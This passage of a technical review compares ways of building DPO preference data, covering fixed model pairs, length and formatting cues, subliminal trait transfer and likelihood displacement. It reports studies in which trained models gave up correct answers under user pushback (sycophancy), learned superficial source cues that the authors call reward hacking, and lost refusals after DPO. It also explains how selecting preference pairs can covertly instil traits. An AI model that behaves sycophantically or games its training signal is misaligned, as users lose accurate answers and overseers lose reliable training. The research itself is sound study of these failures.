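| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.24 | +1.10 | −0.80 | +1.29 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +1.08 | +1.59 | −1.20 | +1.21 | +0.67 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.60 | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −1.32 | −0.37 | −1.40 | −0.45 | −0.88 |
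| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −1.08 | −0.37 | −1.60 | +0.91 | −0.53 |

The five fixed pairs average −0.14, and even the best gave only about a seventh of the original gain.

Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern on seven benchmarks. Training on the original data improved all six, while training on the Qwen3 4B and 0.6B answers improved three and made three worse. The biggest loss was 2.99 points, for Qwen1.5 7B, whose score on a set of short programming tasks fell by 9.3 points. Curci and colleagues trained four of the six models on all five fixed pairs. These pairs did worse than the original data in nearly every case, but Mistral 7B gained 0.80 points from the Gemma pair and 0.52 from the original data.

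Learning rates may explain part of the shortfall. A rate of 1e-6 often badly damaged models trained on fixed pairs, and 1e-7 frequently worked best. Curci and colleagues therefore tried lower rates in later experiments, but the first comparison on six models used the same rates for both kinds of data. They regard this sensitivity as further evidence of a problem with fixed pairs. A developer who switches from judged data to a fixed pair should also retune the learning rate before deciding that the new data is worse.

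The original data had both more sources and a judge, so this comparison cannot show which of them made the difference. Separating the two effects would require having a judge relabel the answers from each fixed pair. Geng and colleagues ran that test on their Qwen 2.5 pair and found no overall benefit from the judge, but they trained a different model, and their fixed pair already worked well.

### Length and style as clues to the label

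Curci and colleagues suspected that the trained models were learning to recognise the larger model's habits. They first checked length, measured in characters.

| Preference data | Chosen answer longer | Median difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.3% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 47.7% | 0 |
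| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 43.8% | −8 |

Always picking the longer answer would match more than 80% of the labels in the Qwen and Gemma pairs. In the OLMo pairs, length is a weak predictor of the label, yet OLMo2-1B-SFT did worse after training on them than on the Qwen pairs, so length alone cannot explain the weak results. The training loss also divides by answer length, which should have reduced the reward for long answers.

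Next they tested whether formatting could reveal the label. They described each answer to a GSM8K arithmetic problem by 11 features, such as bold text, numbered lists, a boxed final answer and the number of LaTeX symbols, but left out length. A simple classifier then used only these features to predict which answers were chosen and which were rejected. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, was 83% for one of the OLMo pairs and 100% for another pair picked as an extreme case. Guessing would give 50%.

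Some of these markers might belong to the expected answer format. Curci and colleagues reply that a marker the task requires should appear in both models' answers, so it could not help the classifier. That is fair if both models follow the format. But if the smaller model often omits a required marker, that marker indicates both the source and a real difference in quality.

The classifiers show that formatting could predict the label on these arithmetic problems, but not that DPO used it. Curci and colleagues give no corresponding figure for the original data, where formatting might also predict the label to some extent. They did not remove the features and retrain, because the relevant features vary between subjects and nobody could list them all in advance.

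Curci and colleagues' evidence from training itself is a gap of about 27% in training accuracy. Fixed pairs had higher accuracy but smaller benchmark gains, which they call reward hacking. Their argument assumes that the quality difference between chosen and rejected answers was the same in both settings, but it may have changed because new models wrote all the answers in the fixed-pair versions. A larger quality difference would also make the labels easier to learn, though it would not explain why benchmark scores barely improved.

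### Nine models without a judge

If source cues are the problem, using more models should help even without a judge. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by average score on instruction-following, arithmetic and coding benchmarks. For each prompt, they picked two tiers at random and one model from each, then marked the answer from the higher tier as chosen. The table shows average changes over seven benchmarks.

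| Trained model | Five fixed pairs, average | Nine models, no judge | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using nine models closed 16% to 39% of the gap to the original data for the first three models, but none of it for Mistral. An intermediate version that used seven of the eight models from the fixed pairs helped less than the nine-model version for every model except Mistral.

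The improvement came mostly from IFEval, where the nine-model data raised Qwen1.5 4B's score by 9.11 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.05. On the other six benchmarks taken together, the nine-model data beat the fixed pairs for Qwen2 and Gemma but did worse for Qwen1.5 and Mistral. The evidence that the new mixture of models helped is therefore good for instruction-following but weak for anything else.

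The design also leaves a strong link between source and label. Top-tier models always write chosen answers, bottom-tier models always write rejected ones, and every pair includes an answer from one of these tiers. A learner that could recognise all nine models would therefore still get every label right. However, it would have to learn nine sets of habits instead of two, and a habit shared by models in different tiers would be less useful for predicting the label.

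Adding models also changed the quality of the answers and the ability gap between sources, so diversity may not explain all of the improvement. A stricter test would hold ability constant, for example by comparing one strong and one weak model with several of each at the same benchmark levels.

### Why other fixed pairs worked better

Geng and colleagues found that training on answers from a fixed pair of models worked as well as training on judged data. Curci and colleagues found that it worked much less well, but the two studies differ in several ways.

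| | Geng and colleagues, main experiments | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, fresh from SFT | OLMo2-1B-SFT and six chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion |
| Best or main pair | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Five pairs, none of them from Qwen 2.5 |
| Sampling | Most likely word at each step for the Llama pair | Temperature 0.2, top-p 0.9 |
| Baseline | Judged data for Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B | Judged data for OLMo 2 1B |
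| Reported result | Best pair, and for Tülu the best of five seeds | Mostly averages over pairs |
| Settings chosen on | The benchmarks they reported | Separate data |

The choice of which model to train explains some of the conflict. In a smaller experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to prefer its own answers to a smaller Llama's. It gained only 0.4 points, similar to the average gains Curci and colleagues saw in finished chat models. The results differ most for SFT models. OLMo-2-7B-SFT gained 5.0 points from Geng and colleagues' pair, while OLMo2-1B-SFT lost 0.14 on average in Curci and colleagues' experiments.

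The relative strength of the sources may matter here. In Geng and colleagues' main experiment, the chosen source was about as good as the trained model overall, and the rejected source was clearly worse. OLMo2-1B-SFT solves 51.9% of GSM8K, but the rejected sources in its three losing versions solve 67.5% (OLMo 2 1B, after its full training) and 79.5% (Gemma 2 9B). DPO may therefore have pushed the model away from answers better than its own. Geng and colleagues explain their two harmful Qwen datasets the same way. But this cannot be the full explanation, because Qwen2 1.5B has a similar GSM8K score, 53.4%, and the OLMo pairs helped it more than any other fixed pair did.

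Sampling at a low temperature can turn a mild difference in two models' habits into a reliable clue to which answer was chosen. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely words. At 0.2, the model raises each word's probability to the fifth power and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the larger model writes the chosen answers and would start a list with a bullet 60% of the time, while the smaller one would do so 40% of the time. At temperature 0.2, these become 88% and 12%, and guessing the chosen answer from the bullet alone is right 88% of the time, up from 60%.

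That makes fixed pairs riskier, but it does not explain the disagreement. Geng and colleagues generated their Llama 3B and 1B answers by always taking the most likely word, which is even more extreme, yet those answers raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average by 3.9 points.

Length is a more promising explanation. Rejected answers were longer on average in Geng and colleagues' data, whereas the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs strongly favoured long answers. How the results were selected also matters, because the best of several runs will usually look better than an average over five pairs. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on Geng and colleagues' best pair, or Tülu-3-8B-SFT on Curci and colleagues' pairs, would show whether the trained model or the data is responsible, but nobody has done either yet.

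### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Sycophantic agreement means giving up a correct answer because the user objects. Blank and colleagues measured it with 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. All 49 models in the study had answered these questions correctly. After each correct answer, a scripted user objected, and the researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

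Eleven of the 17 objections, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong," suggested no other answer. The study's main measure is the average over these eleven. The other six named a particular wrong option. The full results table has columns for each group, the average over all 17 and the gap between the groups. It also gives the share of questions the model got right again on the first turn and the share of second replies with no readable answer.

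| Model | Gives in to a general objection | Gives in when the user names a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 13.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| The same, after DPO on Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| The same, after DPO on the swapped pairs | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| The same, after DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% | 97.0% |
| Official OLMo 3 7B after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
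| Official OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 33.0% | 94.5% |

The article's main text gives 35% for the model trained on the Qwen pairs, but its results table gives 38.1%. By either figure, the trained model gave in far more often than Qwen3 32B, which wrote all the chosen answers. Similarly, the model in the bold-heading experiment wrote far more headings than any training answer contained.

In the official checkpoints, the rate rose from 12.5% to 31.6% during DPO on a mixture of Qwen pairs and judged pairs, and later reinforcement learning did not bring it down, so the problem reached a released model. The judged pairs also contributed to the increase. Blank and colleagues suggest that more capable models tend to be more sycophantic and also write more of the answers that a judge prefers.

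Reversing the labels removed one bad habit, but the model trained on the swapped pairs still agreed with users 82% of the time when they named a wrong option. It was also less useful in general. Its accuracy on the whole MMLU test was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% for the model trained on the original order, partly because 21% of its replies contained no readable choice.

Training with DPO on Tülu 3's prompts does not necessarily increase sycophancy. With the official judged data, DPO lowered the sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%.

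#### Which pairs pass on the habit

Blank and colleagues proposed that a trained model's rate of sycophancy depends on the logarithm of the chosen source's rate divided by the rejected source's rate. This has the same form as the best DPO score for a fixed pair, with sycophancy rates in place of the probabilities of whole answers. When Qwen3 32B writes the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B writes the rejected ones, the value is log(13.6/0.6), or about 3.1. Across pairs from three model families, this value accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

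Individual pairs fit less neatly. All the figures in this table are for general objections, and the starting model's rate was 12.5%.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen source | Rejected source | OLMo 3 7B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Llama 8B over 1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| Llama 8B over 3B | 44.9% | 26.3% | 13.8% |
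| Llama 3B over 1B | 26.3% | 24.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |

In the OLMo 2 pairs, the larger model is less sycophantic than the smaller one. Using the larger model's answers as the chosen ones left the sycophancy rate almost unchanged, while using the smaller model's answers raised it. Preferring a larger model's answers therefore does not always increase sycophancy, and the source models' own behaviour seems to matter.

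The Qwen3 14B and 4B pairs show the opposite pattern. The larger model was slightly less sycophantic, yet using its answers as the chosen ones nearly doubled the trained model's sycophancy rate, while using the smaller model's answers roughly halved it. The Llama results don't match the proposed formula well either, because two sources with almost equal sycophancy rates produced a much larger increase than the 8B and 3B pair.

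Much of the overall correlation comes from Qwen3 0.6B. The trained model's rate was between 28% and 38% when Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected answers, and always below 1% when it wrote the chosen ones. Among the ten pairs without Qwen3 0.6B, the same formula accounts for only about 20% of the variation. The difference between Qwen3 0.6B and the larger Qwen3 models has a strong effect, but they could differ in many ways besides sycophancy.

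#### Looking for the examples responsible

Blank and colleagues searched the full OLMo 3 preference dataset for conversations that might have taught the habit. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and just 11 involved a user correcting a fact. None showed a model wrongly giving in.

Sonnet 5, a large language model, then scored how strongly the two answers in each pair agreed with the user's opinion. Chosen answers scored 0.010 lower than rejected ones on a scale from 0 to 1. When exactly one answer endorsed a false claim by the user, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Judging by these results alone, the pairs should have taught the model to correct its users.

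To find training pairs that might be causing the sycophancy, the researchers measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activity on the sycophancy test, then looked for pairs whose two answers differed in the same direction. Removing the 60,000 closest matches did not reduce sycophancy, although the same method had worked well in earlier research on a different unwanted behaviour.

Training on random subsets showed a gradual effect:

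| Qwen pairs used for training | Rate of giving in to a general objection |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| About 125,000 (all) | 38.1% |

Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the dataset, which fits the audit and the failed filtering. Developers therefore cannot rule out the problem by reading a sample of the data, and deleting a few thousand of the worst examples is unlikely to solve it.

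The habit also appeared with six other preference losses, including SimPO, at rates of 32% to 45%. The 45% figure is unreliable because nearly half of that model's second replies had no readable answer. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as the official DPO model's. Imitating the chosen answers therefore passed on some of the habit, but contrasting them with rejected answers made it much stronger.

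### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning occurs when a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 by instructing a teacher model to love owls and then having it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on these numbers became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The lecture notes *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026) summarise the experiment.

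A judge can also pass on a trait, even if it writes none of the training text. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) tested this with animal preferences and up to 30,000 examples for DPO. A second round of SFT strengthened the effect for every animal tested. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a judge could also pass on a trait through its scores during reinforcement learning. Transfer stopped when they removed the differences between judges' scores, and they detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model.

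The sycophancy result differs from these experiments in two ways. Qwen and Llama answers changed OLMo and Tülu models, so the effect did not need a teacher and student from the same family. The training texts were also ordinary answers that differed visibly in detail, tone and correctness, whereas a reader would notice almost nothing in number sequences. However, *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text also passed positive feelings about subjects such as New York City from one model family to another.

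#### How small biases in preference pairs add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in their own *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer an account that applies directly to preference data. They start with an ordinary dataset and an instruction s that describes some behaviour, such as answering in Spanish. For each pair, a model calculates how much the instruction changes the log-probability of each answer:

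score = [log P(chosen | x, s) − log P(chosen | x)] − [log P(rejected | x, s) − log P(rejected | x)]

Suppose both answers are in English, and an instruction to answer in Spanish lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 40 and the rejected answer's by 43. The pair's score is −40 − (−43) = 3, so the instruction slightly favours the chosen answer even though it makes both less likely. Aden-Ali and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring pairs and train another model on them without the instruction. That model begins to answer in Spanish, although the dataset contains no Spanish.

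Their explanation rests on an approximation that holds fairly well in real models:

log P(y | x, s) ≈ ⟨ψ(x,y), φ(s)⟩

The function ψ turns a prompt and answer into a list of roughly 10,000 numbers, and φ does the same for an instruction. The angle brackets again denote the inner product, so an instruction corresponds to a direction. Each preference pair pushes the trained model along ψ(x,chosen) − ψ(x,rejected). Most pairs are only weakly connected to any given behaviour, but many weak pushes in the same direction can add up to a strong one.

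For example, suppose each pair pushes the model by 0.01 towards a behaviour, plus a random push of about 1 in either direction. After 100 pairs, the consistent pushes total 1 and the random ones typically total about 10. After 90,000 pairs, the consistent pushes total 900 and the random ones only about 300, so the full dataset would have a clear effect even though no single pair would look suspicious.

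Aden-Ali and colleagues found that the selected data worked on models from other families, which Syla and Li attribute to different models sharing roughly the same ψ. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirms that DPO on selected pairs strengthens the intended trait more than DPO on random ones. Transfer through selected pairs may still work differently inside a model than transfer through number sequences. The post *subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right* reports that, in training with adapters (small sets of added weights whose rank limits how much they can change), transfer through selected pairs grew with rank, while transfer through number sequences shrank.

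#### Does this explain the sycophancy result?

When the same two models write every pair, the contrast between them could push the trained model in a consistent direction without anyone selecting examples. The steady rise with dataset size fits this idea. But when Blank and colleagues scored the Qwen pairs with an instruction to yield to social pressure, the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made a model no more sycophantic than 25,000 random ones under OLMo 3's training settings. With settings from Aden-Ali and colleagues' work, the difference was less than 3 points. The same selection method did increase sycophancy when Blank and colleagues applied it to an older, more varied preference dataset.

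Blank and colleagues attribute this to the signal being spread so evenly that no subset contains much more of it than another. The instruction may also have been a poor match for what the trained model learned. It described giving in to pressure, but the Qwen models could differ in a broader habit that produces the same test result.

Obedience is one possible explanation. Several of the objections are commands, such as "Correct yourself immediately," and a model that has learned to follow the latest instruction more closely might change its answer in response. The audit measured agreement with users' opinions, so it would not have detected a difference in obedience. One test would be to have a single model write both answers in each pair, with instructions that make them differ only in obedience, and compare the results with those from pairs that differ only in willingness to give up a correct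 answer.

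## Using the trained model's own answers or those of other models

The two answers in a pair can come from the same source and still be very unlike anything the trained model would write. DPO's best score, log(p/q), depends only on the two sources. But the answers' distance from what the trained model would write affects what else changes during training when DPO makes one answer more likely and the other less likely.

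DPO scores an answer only by how much its log-probability has changed from the reference model's. With β = 0.1, lowering a rejected answer's log-probability by 10 lowers its implicit reward by 1, whether the log-probability falls from −20 to −30 or, for an equally long answer, from −200 to −210. The first drop changes the model's behaviour because the model might plausibly have written an answer at −20. It would never have written the one at −200, so users can notice only the second drop's side effects on other answers.

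### Pushing down an unlikely word

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out these side effects for a single next word. A model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Write p_i for the current probability of word i. If the logits were free to change independently, a gradient step against the rejected word would change them by

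rejected word: −η(1 − p_rejected)

every other word i: +η p_i

The step size η combines the learning rate, β and the pair's current weight in the loss. Every other word's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most.

Suppose a model has four possible next words after "The train arrives". The table uses η = 1, far larger than in real training, to make the changes visible.

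| Next word | Before | After pushing down "promptly" | After pushing down "at" |
|---|---|---|---|
| at | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| around | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| shortly | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| promptly | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

When training pushes down "promptly", which had a probability below 1%, the probability of "at" rises by ten percentage points. Most of that gain comes from the other two words, neither of which was rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this concentration of probability on the top word the squeezing effect. Pushing down the likely word "at" instead spreads its lost probability over the other three words. The squeezing effect is generally stronger when the rejected word is less likely and when the model is already confident in one word.

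DPO also pushes up a chosen word, which lowers the other logits by the same η p_i. If the chosen and rejected words follow the same text, these terms cancel, and only the two words' own logits change. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends the analysis, explains that in whole answers the upward and downward pushes no longer fully cancel once the answers diverge, because each later word then has a different context. The thesis demonstrates this in a tiny model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before it. Training towards random sequences flattened the model's predictions, while training towards some random sequences and away from others made them more sharply peaked.

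### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland then trained Pythia and Qwen models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, both the chosen and rejected answers became less likely, a pattern Lambert also notes. Paraphrases of both answers became less likely too.

To find the missing probability, they took the model's most likely next word at every position in the chosen answer and tracked the log-probability of the resulting text, which rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the chosen answers' log-probability by less, from −130 to −90. Text assembled from the model's top choices need not make sense as an answer, and a model that becomes too confident in those choices tends to repeat phrases. Eight passes is far more than the one Geng and colleagues used, so an ordinary run should show a milder effect.

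The thesis attributes the fall in the chosen answers' probability to many small effects that add up. Each chosen answer's own pair directly raises its probability, but training against the rejected answers in thousands of other pairs lowers it. This second effect grows during training because the rejected answers become less and less likely.

A rejected answer that the trained model wrote itself should cause less squeezing, because it was already fairly likely. Ren and Sutherland tested this without changing the preference pairs. They ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, which made the rejected ones more likely, and then ran DPO. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons against one that had ordinary SFT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. This supports their explanation, although the extra SFT text could have helped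 in other ways. The thesis cautions against using the method when the rejected answers contain harmful material.

When Ren and Sutherland ran supervised fine-tuning on one ChatGPT answer, the model's probabilities for other ChatGPT answers also rose, even when their meanings were very different. They suspect that ChatGPT's answers share a "fingerprint" of favourite phrases. A preference pair that raises or lowers the probability of one ChatGPT answer may therefore make the model's writing more or less like ChatGPT's in general.

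*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that handle images and text. It links squeezing to "easy negatives", which are rejected answers that the model can already tell are worse. DPO gives pairs that contain them less weight, but often still too much. A very weak model probably writes many of these answers. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimizer that avoids them.

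However, removing the rejected answers could lose something useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the contributions of chosen and rejected answers separately. Early in DPO, the chosen answers moved the model towards the target behaviour, while the rejected ones moved it away. Later, the rejected answers began to help on data unlike the training set, which may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT.

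### When the two answers are too similar

Both probabilities can also fall because the chosen and rejected answers resemble each other. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for any fall in the chosen answers' probability. They produced it by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words whose probability rose.

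A model computes a word's logit by multiplying its internal state by a list of numbers that represents the word. Suppose the list has only one number, which is 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal state in the direction (−2) − (−3) = 1. If the state increases by 1, the logits change by 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". "No" rises relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" rises relative to both. In a real model, training also changes the words' own numbers, which favours "No" directly, so displacement occurs only if the effect through the internal state is larger.

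For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score:

CHES = ⟨S_chosen, S_rejected⟩ − ‖S_chosen‖²

Each S is the sum of the model's internal states over all positions in that answer. A high score means that these sums are similar for the two answers. Razin and colleagues trained a model on each of several groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The chosen answers' probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, so answers that look different to a reader can still produce similar internal states in the model.

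Using the trained model's own answers avoids rejected text that the model is very unlikely to write, but two answers from the same model are also more likely to resemble each other than answers from two different models.

### Seven ways of making safety pairs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared the trained model's own answers with answers from other sources. They first trained six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with SFT on a mixture of general and safety data. They then made preference pairs in seven ways for the same 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and trained each model on each of the seven sets with DPO.

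In the safety test, the trained models answered 100 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts that models should refuse. GPT-4o scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. A separate keyword measure counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrases. Lower numbers are safer in every column.

| Chosen and rejected answers | Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o | Six models, GPT-4o | Six models, keywords |
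|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, ranked by a reward model | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Answers from 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Answers from the six trained models, ranked by a reward model | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Original pairs, labelled by people | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Larger models' answers over own answers | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o's answers over own answers | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
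| Human-chosen answers over own answers | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

GPT-4o scored all six models as safest when they were trained on ranked pairs of their own answers. The three methods that always used the model's own answer as the rejected one gave the least safe results. Repeating the experiment with prompts from another safety dataset produced a similar pattern.

The choice of source barely affected general ability on average. Wang and colleagues trained separate versions on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and no model's average over five benchmarks varied by more than two percentage points across the seven methods. Some individual scores changed much more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU after training with GPT-4o's answers as chosen and its own as rejected, compared with 47% after training on the original pairs, but it gained 11 points on TruthfulQA. The benchmarks are also a weak measure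 of how well a model writes.

#### The shortcut explanation

Wang and colleagues argue that models learned superficial differences between the sources of the answers instead of safety. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. When the model wrote both and the answers were then ranked, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high. A linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected answers overlapped much more when the model had written both.

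Across all the models and datasets, attacks succeeded least often when the classifier did moderately well. Wang and colleagues suggest that very easy pairs encourage shortcuts, while very hard ones have weak or inconsistent labels. Their explanation is reasonable, but a classifier that separates safe answers from unsafe ones would also do well, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that there is a shortcut.

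They then tried to remove the supposed shortcuts from the pairs with human-chosen answers, where the attack success rate was 0.51:

- Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers gave 0.49.
- Deleting list symbols, speaker labels and other stray markers gave 0.60.
- Keeping only pairs that GPT-4 rated equally relevant to the prompt gave 0.53.

With 100 test prompts, the standard error of a difference is about 7 percentage points, so none of these differences is clearly larger than chance. The rate also stayed far from that of ranked own answers. If a source cue was responsible, it was something subtler or a combination of several features.

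#### What the comparison leaves open

Unlike ranked own answers, the three worst methods use a second source of answers and have no reward model to check which answer is better. Wang and colleagues describe versions in which a reward model ranks the trained model's own answers against those of GPT-4o or a larger model, but their results tables have no figures for these. The pool of 11 models is a fairer comparison because it uses a reward model. For Llama-3.1-8B, its rate of 0.30 is much closer to 0.16 than to 0.56.

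Results with the original SafeRLHF pairs are also evidence against distance from the trained model being the main cause. Other models wrote both answers in those pairs, and people labelled them. Replacing only the rejected answers with the trained model's own raised the average attack success rate from 0.26 to 0.57, even though the new rejected answers were more likely under the trained model and so should have reduced squeezing.

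Unchecked labels could explain this increase. The human-chosen answer was only the better of two, so it may sometimes have complied with a harmful request. If the trained model refused that request after safety SFT, the pair would teach it to prefer complying. GPT-4o probably refuses most such requests, so unchecked labels are a less likely explanation for its pairs. If both models refuse, DPO lowers the probability of the trained model's own way of refusing and raises that of GPT-4o's, which the trained model may have been much less likely to produce. The lost probability could go to compliance, as it went to "Yes" when Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never". Ranking the answers and discarding pairs in which both are refusals would test these explanations.

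With only 100 test prompts, the difference between 0.16 and 0.30 has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is modest evidence on its own, although the direction was the same for all six models. The two safety measures also give different results for the pool of 11 models. By the keyword measure, training on the pool's answers was at least as safe as training on a model's own answers for every model, and clearly safer on average. GPT-4o's judgment is probably more reliable, since an answer can be harmless without a standard refusal phrase. But because this comparison depends on the measure, it is less certain than the large gap between the ranked and unranked methods.

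Wang and colleagues' results table also has no attack success rates from before DPO, so it doesn't show whether the unranked methods made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

### Own answers can also make a model less safe

Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe prompts more often by training them on their own answers. Each model answered every prompt twice, and a judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a general reward model to break ties. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Results on new prompts were similar.

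Both models already refused most of these requests, so more than 70% of the prompts produced two refusals. DPO then trained the models to prefer one refusal to another, and probability moved from refusals to harmful answers. Refusal rates rose instead when the models were trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, or on answers from many other models with labels from people.

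How the two studies picked their pairs may explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues sampled several answers per prompt and paired the ones a reward model scored highest and lowest, which makes the two answers more likely to differ in safety. Razin and colleagues had only two samples per prompt. The chosen answer therefore has to be clearly better in the respect the developer wants to change, even when both answers come from the trained model.

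### How good the chosen answer should be

If outside answers are better than the trained model's own, their quality might justify the extra distance. To study the effect of quality, Pan and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different pairings of answers to the same prompts. A reward model ranked five answers to each prompt. The table shows the results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, and its last column averages scores on school arithmetic, general knowledge, instruction-following and truthfulness.

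| Chosen over rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| Medium over worst | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| High over worst | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best over low | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best over medium | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 69.1 |

Improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Making the rejected answer worse by the same number of ranks, from high to worst, added only 2.9. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen answer's quality matters most.

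Another experiment kept the chosen answers identical and changed the rejected ones to widen the gap between their reward-model scores. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 in a different set added 0.8. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

The evidence that the chosen answer matters more is weaker outside AlpacaEval 2. On the other four benchmarks together, improving the chosen answer added 2.9 points and worsening the rejected one added 2.1. AlpacaEval 2's judge may give higher scores to the same style as the reward model that sorted the answers. The answers also came from several models, so each quality level may contain a different mix of models.

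#### Reconciling this with delta learning

Pan and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to expect a model to end up much better than the chosen answers. Geng and colleagues, using the same starting model, found gains from chosen answers that were no better than what the model could already write. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, since Pan and colleagues' low-over-worst pairs still doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score and produced more than half of the best version's gain on the other benchmarks. A model can therefore learn something from weak answers, even if it learns more from better ones.

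The prompts may also matter. On 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations, training on low-over-worst pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 15.2 but lowered the average of the other four benchmarks from 65.0 to 63.1. Most of that drop came from instruction-following.

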